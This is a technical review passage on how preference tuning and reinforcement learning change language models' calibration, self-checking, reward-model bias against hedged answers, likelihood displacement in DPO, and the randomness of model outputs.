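When a model checks its own work in writing, it gives a yes-or-no signal that a user can see without access to probabilities. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, tested how DPO affects this signal. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sampled solutions to GSM8K problems until they had right and wrong ones. They trained one version to prefer right solutions to wrong ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts on a proposed answer to incorrect verdicts. At test time, each model solved a problem, then checked its answer and wrote PASS or FAIL.

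The starting model flagged 67.8% of its own errors. The version trained on solutions flagged 44.7%, and the version trained on verdicts flagged 46.3%. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| | Starting model | Trained on solutions | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 350 | 350 | 250 |
| Errors | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| Errors flagged | 40 | 21 | 19 |
| Errors passed | 19 | 26 | 22 |
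| Right answers flagged | 39 | 31 | 9 |

The version trained on solutions was more accurate, at 86.6% versus 83.1%, but its own check missed more errors. Xie and colleagues found a similar result on GSM8K, using a different model and a different way of measuring confidence. However, the numbers here are small. Each drop in the share of errors flagged is a little over two standard errors, and the rise from 19 to 26 missed errors could easily be due to chance.

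Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that DPO made the models more confident in their outputs. This could happen because a model became more reluctant to write FAIL, which would reduce both correct flags and false alarms, or because it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Signal-detection theory offers a rough way to separate a change in how readily the model objects from a change in how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. It uses both rates to estimate how far apart the checker places right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The distance is about 1.6 for the starting model, 1.6 for the version trained on verdicts and 1.1 for the version trained on solutions. Training on verdicts therefore seems to have made the model less likely to object without making it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while training on solutions may have done some of both.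 These estimates are imprecise because there were only 41 to 59 errors per model.

The difference matters to a nurse. Reluctance to object comes from a badly set cut-off, which a user could correct by choosing a stricter one if the model gave a graded confidence, but not if it gave only PASS or FAIL.

As in the three-way comparison, the pairs came from known answers, not from anyone's preferences. The starting model had also been through Meta's full post-training, so the study again shows the effect of additional DPO.

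### Verifiable rewards in mathematics

The last stage of Tülu 3 suggests that sharpening isn't peculiar to preference data and also occurs when models are trained on checked answers. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail for mathematics in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same problems in three ways: SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, GRPO with a reward for right final answers, and distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and is corrected token by token using the stronger model's probabilities.

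Researchers measured a model's confidence by how sharply its next-token probabilities concentrated on a few options, and used this measure before the model started reasoning to predict whether it would solve the problem. The average AUROC over four sets of competition and other mathematics problems was 0.594 for the starting model, 0.526 after SFT, 0.644 after distillation and 0.320 after GRPO.

The GRPO model's AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance, meaning that the model tended to be more confident at the start on problems it went on to get wrong. Confidence was measured on a single token at the start of the solution, so it may reflect little more than how fixed the model's opening phrase has become. Sending the problems with the lowest confidence to a human expert would tend to catch fewer errors than choosing problems at random.

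The ranking reversed after the reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, first among all the solutions and then among the 10% with the highest confidence.

| Version | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% |

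Only the GRPO model gained much from the filter. At the start of a solution, its confidence barely indicated whether the solution was right, but once it had committed to an approach, right solutions had higher confidence than wrong ones. In the distilled model, wrong solutions ended up with the higher confidence.

The average makes the gain for GRPO look more secure than it is. Most of the gain comes from two sets of 30 problems each, and accuracy on one of them rose from 29% to 41%. On the largest set, with 500 problems, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.7%. The vote also compares solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell which problems it got right, which is what a pharmacist with 1,000 different doses needs to know.

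### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how confident the models were to begin with. If a model is already almost certain of everything, further training can hardly raise its confidence. In an extreme example, Damani and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B-Instruct verifiable-reward training on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Accuracy rose from 16% to 62% and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38. The lower ECE doesn't show that the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it equals the new error rate, as it would if the model were certain of every answer. AUROC, which measures that separation, fell slightly from 0.55 to 0.51.

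The DPO experiment by Xie and colleagues is a milder case of the same thing. Only 14% of answers from Tülu's SFT checkpoint had a confidence of 0.95 or more, so it had more room to become overconfident, and DPO raised that share to 24%. The same preference tuning can therefore lower ECE in one model and increase confident errors in another that starts out less confident.

The amount of preference tuning also differs between experiments. The small effects come from light training, either RLHF with LoRA or one pass over 3,000 pairs. The larger effects come from a developer's full DPO stage or from ten passes over a small dataset. LoRA does not guarantee a small effect, though, because Nikazad and Ramanujan used it and found a large fall in flagged errors after about 119 steps.

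The results also depend on the measure. ECE, which mostly tracks reliability, shows no consistent harm from the preference step. The evidence of harm is thinner for AUROC and the share of errors flagged, which are closer to resolution, but it is more worrying for high-precision work because it comes from arithmetic. In both studies that applied DPO to GSM8K, the model became more accurate but its errors became harder to find. These studies cover only two small models and a few hundred errors, and neither used ordinary preference data, so they don't establish a general effect.

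Only one of the controlled DPO experiments used human choices. Huang and colleagues repeated their one-pass run on the tuned Mistral-7B with 3,000 pairs from a dataset of conversational replies compared by Anthropic's raters. Confident errors rose from 1,615 to 1,718, about four times the increase with the AI-judged pairs, but ECE rose only from 0.357 to 0.362, a quarter of the increase with those pairs.

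## What reward models and human raters prefer

According to the RLHF formula, tuning raises or lowers a model's stated confidence depending on whether confident or hedged replies earn more reward. To find out which do, researchers have shown reward models and people the same answer worded with different degrees of certainty. Reward models mostly score the hedged version lower, even when the answer is wrong and a hedge would be appropriate.

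### Stated confidence in early and current chat models

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an early study of stated confidence in tuned models, had encouraging results. It tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. Token probabilities were unavailable for many commercial models, so the researchers estimated them from the agreement among ten sampled answers and compared the estimates with the models' stated confidence percentages.

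Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 12 of the 15 comparisons. GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 against 0.078 on trivia, 0.201 against 0.219 on science and 0.350 against 0.445 on misconceptions. The exceptions were Claude 1 on science and misconceptions and Claude 2 on science. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped further and cut GPT-4's ECE on science to 0.056. Tian and colleagues took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

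Some of this advantage disappears after recalibration. With both signals temperature-scaled, agreement among answers had a better Brier score than stated confidence on trivia for four of the five models. The study compared two ways of measuring the same tuned models' confidence, so it doesn't show whether tuning improved or worsened their stated confidence.

Later results are less favourable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models' stated percentages were less well calibrated after tuning, and that the tuned models' percentages were much less well calibrated than P(True). Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered study of current commercial models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest ones. A nurse who relied on these percentages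 would get too little warning about hard calculations, which most need a second check.

### Reward models and attached confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied the reward as a possible cause of overconfidence. They first compared two open models before and after preference tuning, one tuned by RLHF and the other by DPO. Each model answered commonsense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. After tuning, the ratings covered less of the scale and were mostly near the top.

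The researchers then took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10 and attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) score to each answer, such as "Confidence: 9". A good reward model should give a poor answer a higher reward when its stated confidence is low than when it is high.

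Given two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low one, the reward models tested usually rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, they picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores. All the models showed this bias to some degree, but it was weaker without the instruction to state a confidence.

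The answers RewardBench labels as worse are not always wrong, though. One rejected answer is a brief but reasonable description of how to clean a car, and it isn't obvious that it deserves a confidence of 2. The test shows that a randomly chosen confidence number affects the reward scores, which is a fault in any case, but it doesn't measure how often the bias favours a false answer.

### What reinforcement learning did to stated confidence

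Leng and colleagues then trained language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. The averages below are calculated from their results for Llama 3 8B, answering directly, on six tests that include GSM8K, science questions and professional exams. Implied confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which assumes the model is overconfident throughout.

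| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 | 94% |
| PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 | 95% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 | 100% |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 | 92% |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 | 87% |

According to the paper's summary, ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but the paper's figures for Llama don't support this. ECE fell on nine of the twelve Llama tests, counting those with and without written reasoning. Stated confidence rose slightly, while accuracy rose more. For the other model, Mistral-7B, ECE rose on most tests, but usually by less than 0.01.

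The third row of the table is better evidence that the reward model's bias matters. Ordinary PPO used prompts that never asked for a confidence score, so there were few scores for the bias to affect. The third run used the same reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn prompts asked for a score. Llama's average stated confidence rose to nearly 100%, and its AUROC fell almost to the level of guessing, where recalibration can do very little.

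Mistral's stated confidence barely rose under the same treatment. Its penalty for moving away from the SFT model started five times as strong as Llama's, and its learning rate was one fifth as high. Both settings would limit the effect of a biased reward, although the two runs also used different reward models.

### Two corrections to the reward

PPO-M corrects the reward model before the language model is trained. Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers that clearly differed in quality and made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each answer. They then trained the reward model further to score the high-confidence copy higher for the better answer and the low-confidence copy higher for the worse one. This method needs no answer key, but it uses raters' preferences as a substitute for correctness.

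PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. The program removes the stated confidence from the reply, gets a reward *r* for what remains, and compares it with a running average *m* of recent rewards. With *s* as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

Suppose the running average reward is 1. An answer with a reward of 1.5 rises to 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and stays at 1.5 if it states 50%. An answer with a reward of 0.5 drops to 0.1 at 90% confidence but rises to 0.9 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward for above-average answers and lowers it for below-average ones.

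Like the linear score, this formula isn't a proper scoring rule, because the best confidence to report is always 0% or 100%, whatever the true chance of being right. The running average also mixes easy and hard prompts, so a correct answer to a hard question could score below it.

Both corrections lowered Llama's ECE, PPO-C more than PPO-M. AUROC hardly changed in these tests, so the improvement came from the model stating lower confidence, with little gain in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Applying both corrections together gave an average ECE of 0.436, worse than ordinary PPO. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests general conversation, stayed close to ordinary PPO's 8.00, at 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C.

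Adding the PPO-M comparisons to DPO produced the largest gain for arithmetic. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it lowered a DPO-tuned Mistral model's ECE from 0.42 to 0.19 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. Further DPO on the same data without the confidence comparisons reached only 0.35 and 0.60, so most of the gain came from the comparisons. The benefit was smaller for a Llama model, whose AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.61 while its accuracy fell from 58% to 53%.

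### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved since then, but in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in recent ones. They tested four recent models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and an older one based on the DeBERTa network. Each model scored answers in a direct form ("The answer is...") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). A reward model should score a right answer above a wrong one even if the right answer is hedged, and a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one.

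The results for multiple-choice versions of GSM8K problems are the most relevant to dose calculations. The last column gives the result after the researchers edited the reward model.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | The same, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.7% | 26.5% | 68.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 47.1% | 78.1% |
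| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 1.8% | 25.4% | 58.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 5.6% | 35.1% | 68.2% |
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 32.0% | 50.8% |

Before editing, all five models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time. The benchmark leader, Skywork Llama 8B, did so on almost three quarters of the problems. Across all four question sets, hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

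Every model showed the bias, but its strength varied. The AllenAI model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, but it strongly penalized hedges on the other three sets. DeBERTa had the smallest average penalty, at 9.4 points, compared with 22.6 to 30.6 for the others. This doesn't make it a good reward model, since in another test it did no better than chance at choosing between right and wrong arithmetic solutions of ordinary length.

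Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward model. They recorded the model's final-layer activations, a list of numbers for each reply, for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the average activations for the two versions gives a direction that represents hedging. Before the model scores a reply, the edit subtracts the part of the reply's activations that lies along this direction. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

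The edited scores also depended more on whether the reward model ranked the question correctly. On MMLU, Skywork Llama 8B had scored the direct form higher about 99% of the time, whether or not it ranked the question correctly. After the edit, it did so on 65% of the questions it ranked correctly and 34% of those it got wrong. Arithmetic improved less, at 60% and 51%, so the reward model still scored the direct form higher about half the time on problems it got wrong.

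Labels of low, medium and high confidence were harder to correct. The researchers measured the correlation between the label that earned the highest reward and whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. The directions seem to contain useful information about correctness in some models, so a developer would have to tune the strength of the edit for each model.

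### How raters judge hedged and assertive answers

Reward models learn from human comparisons, so their bias against hedging could start with the raters. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined both the DeBERTa reward model and its training data. On questions about capital cities, the model scored plain phrasing highest, with an average of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for phrases of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" and −1.86 for hedges.

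The training data had a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% vs. 2.72%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

"Bias" may be too strong a word for the hedging result, because the comparison doesn't hold correctness constant. In the same paper's tests of nine chat models on MMLU, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of answers with phrases of certainty. If hedged answers in the training data were also wrong more often, a careful rater would have rejected more of them. A reward model trained on those choices could still learn to penalize hedging itself, because hedges are easier to detect than errors.

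Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested more directly whether tone affects a rater's judgement. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

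| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the gap between the error rates the two groups reported was larger for assertive answers. It was 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones, an increase of a little over two standard errors.

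Assertive answers also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the ratings, or good answers may simply sound more assertive. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and few had one exact answer. A pharmacist who recalculated the dose in each answer before rating it would have less reason to rely on tone, but a rater paid to compare many answers might not do the calculation.

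### How users read a model's confidence

Users, like raters, have trouble judging how accurate a model's answers are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, but not the models' probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

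The researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to better answers might have expected too many correct ones. But in a second experiment, the explanations began with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at estimating accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

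Users can rely on a plain statement as readily as on one that claims certainty. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the beginning of a reply to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on about 90% of the replies that expressed certainty and about 90% of the plain statements, but looked up the answer after about 90% of the hedged replies. So if tuning only removes "I'm not sure" from a reply about a drug dose, a nurse may still treat the dose as if the model had said it was certain.

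Early overconfidence also had lasting effects. In another version of the game, people answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on the reply. One group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. They made the right decision on 76% of those questions and 86% of the remaining 30, even though the confidence of the later replies always matched whether they were correct. Another group, which saw five hedged right answers early on, went from 66% to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that users recover more easily from needless hedging than from false confidence.

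### How much the preference for certainty explains

The evidence supports the idea that human preferences can make models overconfident. Raters reject hedged answers slightly more often and miss more errors in assertive ones, reward models penalize hedges heavily, and training on such a reward can push stated confidence to its maximum. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that the base and SFT versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than phrases of certainty, while the RLHF version did the reverse. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Claude Instant, however, still hedged more often than they expressed certainty.

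How much the bias contributes is much less clear. The best estimate comes from two of the Llama runs by Leng and colleagues, which differed only in the reward model. Some of the prompts in both runs asked for confidence. Implied confidence was nearly 100% with the ordinary reward model and 92% with the corrected one. That difference of about eight percentage points is probably larger than the effect of the bias alone, because the corrected reward model actively favours low confidence on poor answers.

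Most of that model's overconfidence was there before PPO. The SFT version had an implied confidence of 94% but an accuracy of 51.5%. On GSM8K without written reasoning, it stated about 98% confidence but was right 12% of the time. A reward neutral about certainty would have left nearly all of that gap.

These experiments also concern a model's stated confidence. They can't show how much of the change in token probabilities comes from a preference for certainty, because RLHF and DPO can sharpen those probabilities even if every answer in the training data has the same tone. To measure that share, a developer would have to tune the same SFT model twice, on two sets of preference data that differ only in how raters treated hedges, and compare the stated confidence and token probabilities of the two resulting models.

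## Exact numbers and stated ranges

Overconfidence does less harm when the number is right, so preference tuning's effect on numeric accuracy also matters. Developers who publish results for each training stage mostly report higher mathematics scores after preference tuning, although DPO can also make a correct number less likely. Tuned models do much worse when asked for a range that should contain the true value.

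### Numeric accuracy after each stage

When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the reinforcement-learning stage lowered its scores on some public language tests, an effect known as an alignment tax. According to Türkoğlu, mixing pretraining updates into the tuning reduced these losses without making labellers like the answers less, but some losses remained, including on translation. A year later, OpenAI found that the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 had almost the same average exam score.

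More detailed results are available for recent open models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, as reported by Lambert and colleagues for Tülu 3 and by Ettinger and colleagues for Olmo 3. Unlike the Instruct models, the Think models write long reasoning before they answer. The two teams used different test settings, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

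| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |

DPO raised the scores of five of the seven models. It also raised all three Tülu models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the 8B model went from 76.2% to 84.3%. The four Olmo models improved at the DPO stage on all three of their harder mathematics tests. Two of these tests are AIME competition papers, whose answers are whole numbers. On the 2025 paper, the 32B Instruct model went from 8.2% to 23.3%.

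The two declines on MATH are small but would matter in high-precision work. Olmo 3 Think 7B made 56 errors per 1,000 problems before DPO and 76 after, an increase of about a third. This is unlikely to be noise, since Ettinger and colleagues found that MATH scores typically vary by only about 0.25 points between runs of the same model. Both models' scores rose above their pre-DPO levels in the final stage, which included rewards for checked answers.

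The gains may also be narrower than the MATH scores suggest. Lambert and colleagues chose their data and settings without looking at results on some tests, including DeepMind Mathematics, which has 56 categories of arithmetic and algebra questions. On this test, DPO took the 8B model from 32.3% to 33.0% and the 70B model from 49.7% to 49.4%, although the same models gained about ten and nine points on MATH. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions require counting or adding figures from a passage, the 8B model's score rose by 1.2 points and the 70B model's fell by 3.1. Checking a set of accounts is arguably closer to DROP than to competition mathematics.

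### Why the preference stage helped

The answer pairs in these projects reflected differences in model ability much more than anyone's taste. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues took every winning answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and every losing answer from one with 0.6 billion parameters, without having a judge compare them. The larger model is right much more often, so training on these pairs mostly rewards better reasoning. For the Instruct models, they added pairs judged by GPT-4.1, but made sure that weak models supplied some of the answers and used the worst answer as the loser.

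The contrast between good and bad answers was necessary. Further SFT on the large Qwen model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but pairing the same answers with bad ones made them useful. In an earlier attempt, most of the models supplying answers were strong, and training on those pairs brought no improvement.

Some of the improvement may come from longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues note that preference data tends to favour length and that longer answers help with reasoning tasks. They also found that scores on each kind of task peaked after a certain amount of DPO and then declined, so they tried several dataset sizes and learning rates and chose among the results. The published figures may therefore overstate what DPO would achieve if a developer did not watch the mathematics scores as carefully. Even when accuracy rises, the remaining errors can be harder to find, as they were when Xie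 and colleagues tested DPO on GSM8K.

### How DPO can make the right number less likely

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers that found DPO tends to hurt mathematics and reasoning. This may be due to the effect Wills and colleagues described, where the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers grows while both probabilities fall.

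Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer the correct dose of 11.25 millilitres to an incorrect 11.52, and that each answer starts with a log-probability of −2, a probability of 13.5%. After training, the correct dose is at −4 and the incorrect one at −9. The gap has grown from 0 to 5, so with a β of 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. But the probability of the correct dose has dropped from 13.5% to 1.8%, and that of the incorrect dose to almost zero. About 25 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not depend on whether those answers are correct.

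The loss also makes it easier to push the wrong answer down than to pull the right one up. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the right answer in this example could add at most 2 to the gap, even if the model became certain of it, while the wrong answer's log-probability can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) plots the loss and shows that it is lowest when the losing answer's probability is near zero, whatever the winner's probability.

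Numbers that share most of their digits cause another problem. If the model writes the two doses as "11", "." and then "25" or "52", the first two tokens have the same probabilities in both answers and cancel out of the ratio. The model could therefore become much less likely to begin its answer with "11" without changing the loss.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Earlier researchers had attributed it to long answers, interference between training examples or the preceding SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed the first two possible causes by training models on a single prompt with one-token answers, and they still found the fall, even in base models that had not gone through SFT.

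Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. They call this kind of displacement catastrophic. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes", which they call benign. For a nurse, a shift in probability from "11.25" to "11¼" would be harmless, but a shift to "112.5" would risk a tenfold error.

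### Why similar answers cause the problem

A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the token's vector with a vector for the text so far. Training the model to prefer token A to token B moves the text's vector in the direction of A's vector minus B's. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector points in that direction, and such a token's score can rise more than A's.

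For example, let A's list be (3, 1), B's (3, −1) and a third token C's (0, 3). A and B are similar because they share the large first number. Subtracting B from A cancels it and leaves the direction (0, 2). One step in this direction raises A's score by 2, lowers B's by 2 and raises C's by 6. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, they end with about 52%, 1% and 47%. A is now much more likely than B but less likely than before, because C gained probability even though it wasn't in the training example.

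This is a simplified version of the analysis by Razin and colleagues, who also derive a measure of which training pairs carry the greatest risk. Let *H*₁ be the sum of the model's internal lists for the text before each token of the winning answer, and *H*₂ the same sum for the losing answer. Their score, called CHES, is

*H*₁ · *H*₂ − *H*₁ · *H*₁.

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. In the dose example, the text before each of the three tokens is the same in both answers, so *H*₁ equals *H*₂ and the score is zero, the highest possible for two sums of equal magnitude.

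Two other papers support the link with similarity. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a preferred answer also raised the probability of close paraphrases but barely affected unrelated answers. If the rejected answer is close to the preferred one, lowering its probability could lower the preferred answer's probability in the same way. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the preferred answer's probability can fall when the two answers are similar. In its example run, that probability rose slowly, then declined, so a developer who checked only the early steps would have missed the decline.

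When a model is tuned on doses or accounts, the most useful wrong answers to train against seem to be near misses, such as two swapped digits, because a checker is most likely to overlook them. But near misses are also the most likely to displace the right answer when paired with it. The Olmo data may have avoided this problem by pairing answers from strong and weak models, which would usually have differed throughout. Ettinger and colleagues did not test that explanation.

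### Attempts to prevent displacement

The simplest remedy adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping the winning answer likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

DPO loss − α × log π(*w*) / length of *w*,

where *w* is the winning answer, its length is in tokens and α is 1. In the dose example, the fall from −2 to −4 adds 0.67 to the new term for a three-token answer, while the DPO part improves by only 0.22. The total loss gets worse, so training no longer favours that change.

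Pang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Llama-2-70B-Chat. The model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. The accuracies on new problems were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the winning solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% |
| The same, after four rounds with new pairs | 81.6% |

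The log-probability of the winning solutions fell during ordinary DPO and rose with the added term. Ordinary DPO still improved accuracy by six points. A correct solution can be worded in many ways, so a model can become less likely to write one particular solution but more likely to reach the right answer. This fall in log-probability, called displacement, is therefore a warning sign, but only a test on new problems can show whether it has done harm.

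*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) tested the added term on models that solve problems over several turns, and performance got worse. The term made winning answers more likely, with an average log-probability of −126 compared with −166 without it, but it also made losing answers more likely, at −222 compared with −350. The paper concludes that the term made the model's output concentrate even more on a narrow set of answers.

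DPOP (Pal et al., 2024) penalizes the model only when the preferred response's probability drops below its starting value. *Rethinking DPO* argues that DPOP shares DPO's basic flaw, because the loss is still lowest when the rejected response's probability approaches zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL penalty that DPO is based on.

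Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own replies. Its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss. The experiment did not test numerical answers, and in a dataset that pairs correct doses with near misses, the same filter might remove most of the useful pairs.

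### Random numbers and simulation

Some numeric tasks have no single right answer. An analyst who uses a model to simulate customers, patients or equipment failures needs the simulated values to occur with the right frequencies, so any sharpening of the probabilities is an error.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 replies from each. They tested the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 in base form, after each stage of Tülu 3's training and after Meta's own post-training. Each number should have come up about 9% of the time. The base models favoured 7 slightly, and the tuned models favoured it heavily. On a standard measure of distance from equal frequencies, the tuned models scored at least roughly ten times higher than the base models. Among the tuned models, the SFT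 version was closest to uniform, while Meta's version gave 7 most of the time. Adjusting the temperature did not remove the bias.

Asking for ten numbers in one reply made the frequencies more even. At 70B, the three Tülu versions were even closer to uniform than the base model, partly because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats and have none only about once in 650 tries, but for every tuned model the most common number of repeats was zero.

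Avoiding repeats would distort a simulation even if each number appeared with the right frequency. The average of ten independent random integers from 0 to 10 has a standard deviation of 1.0. If all ten must be different, the standard deviation is only 0.32, because each set contains every integer except one. A risk estimate based on such sets would understate the standard deviation by about two thirds.

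West and Potts also had the models play hide and seek. Each model chose one of seven hiding places, and an opponent that could see the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A model's loss rate therefore estimates the average probability it gave to its most likely place. The best strategy is to choose each place with equal probability, which loses 14% of the time.

| Version | Losses, 8B | Losses, 70B |
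|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| Tülu SFT | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| Tülu DPO | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Tülu final | 77.6% | 66.8% |

SFT caused the largest increase at both sizes, and DPO added another 16 to 18 percentage points. The last stage made little difference. The game is useful evidence about sharpening because no place is more correct than another, so the models can't have become more certain by learning the answer. However, the prompt explained the game but didn't tell the model to be unpredictable, so a tuned model may have treated the request as a question with one best reply. The number test doesn't have this problem because it explicitly asked for a uniform choice.

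In simple cases, the practical solution is to have the model write code that calls a random-number generator. This is harder when the model has to generate complete profiles of made-up customers or patients, because their characteristics depend on one another and the analyst may not know the right distribution.

### Scoring a range

Many numeric questions call for a range instead of a single value. An engineer asking at what load a part will fail might want a range that contains the true figure 99% of the time. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated ranges, so a calibrated model's 99% ranges should have 99% coverage.

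Coverage alone is a poor target. A model could reach 99% by giving a range from zero to a trillion on 99 questions and an absurd one on the hundredth. The interval score, the proper score for ranges, also takes account of width. For a range from *L* to *U* with a stated confidence of 1 − α, it is

(*U* − *L*) + (2/α) × (distance of the true value from the range),

where the distance is zero if the range contains the true value. Lower scores are better. For a 99% range, α is 0.01 and each unit of distance costs 200 points.

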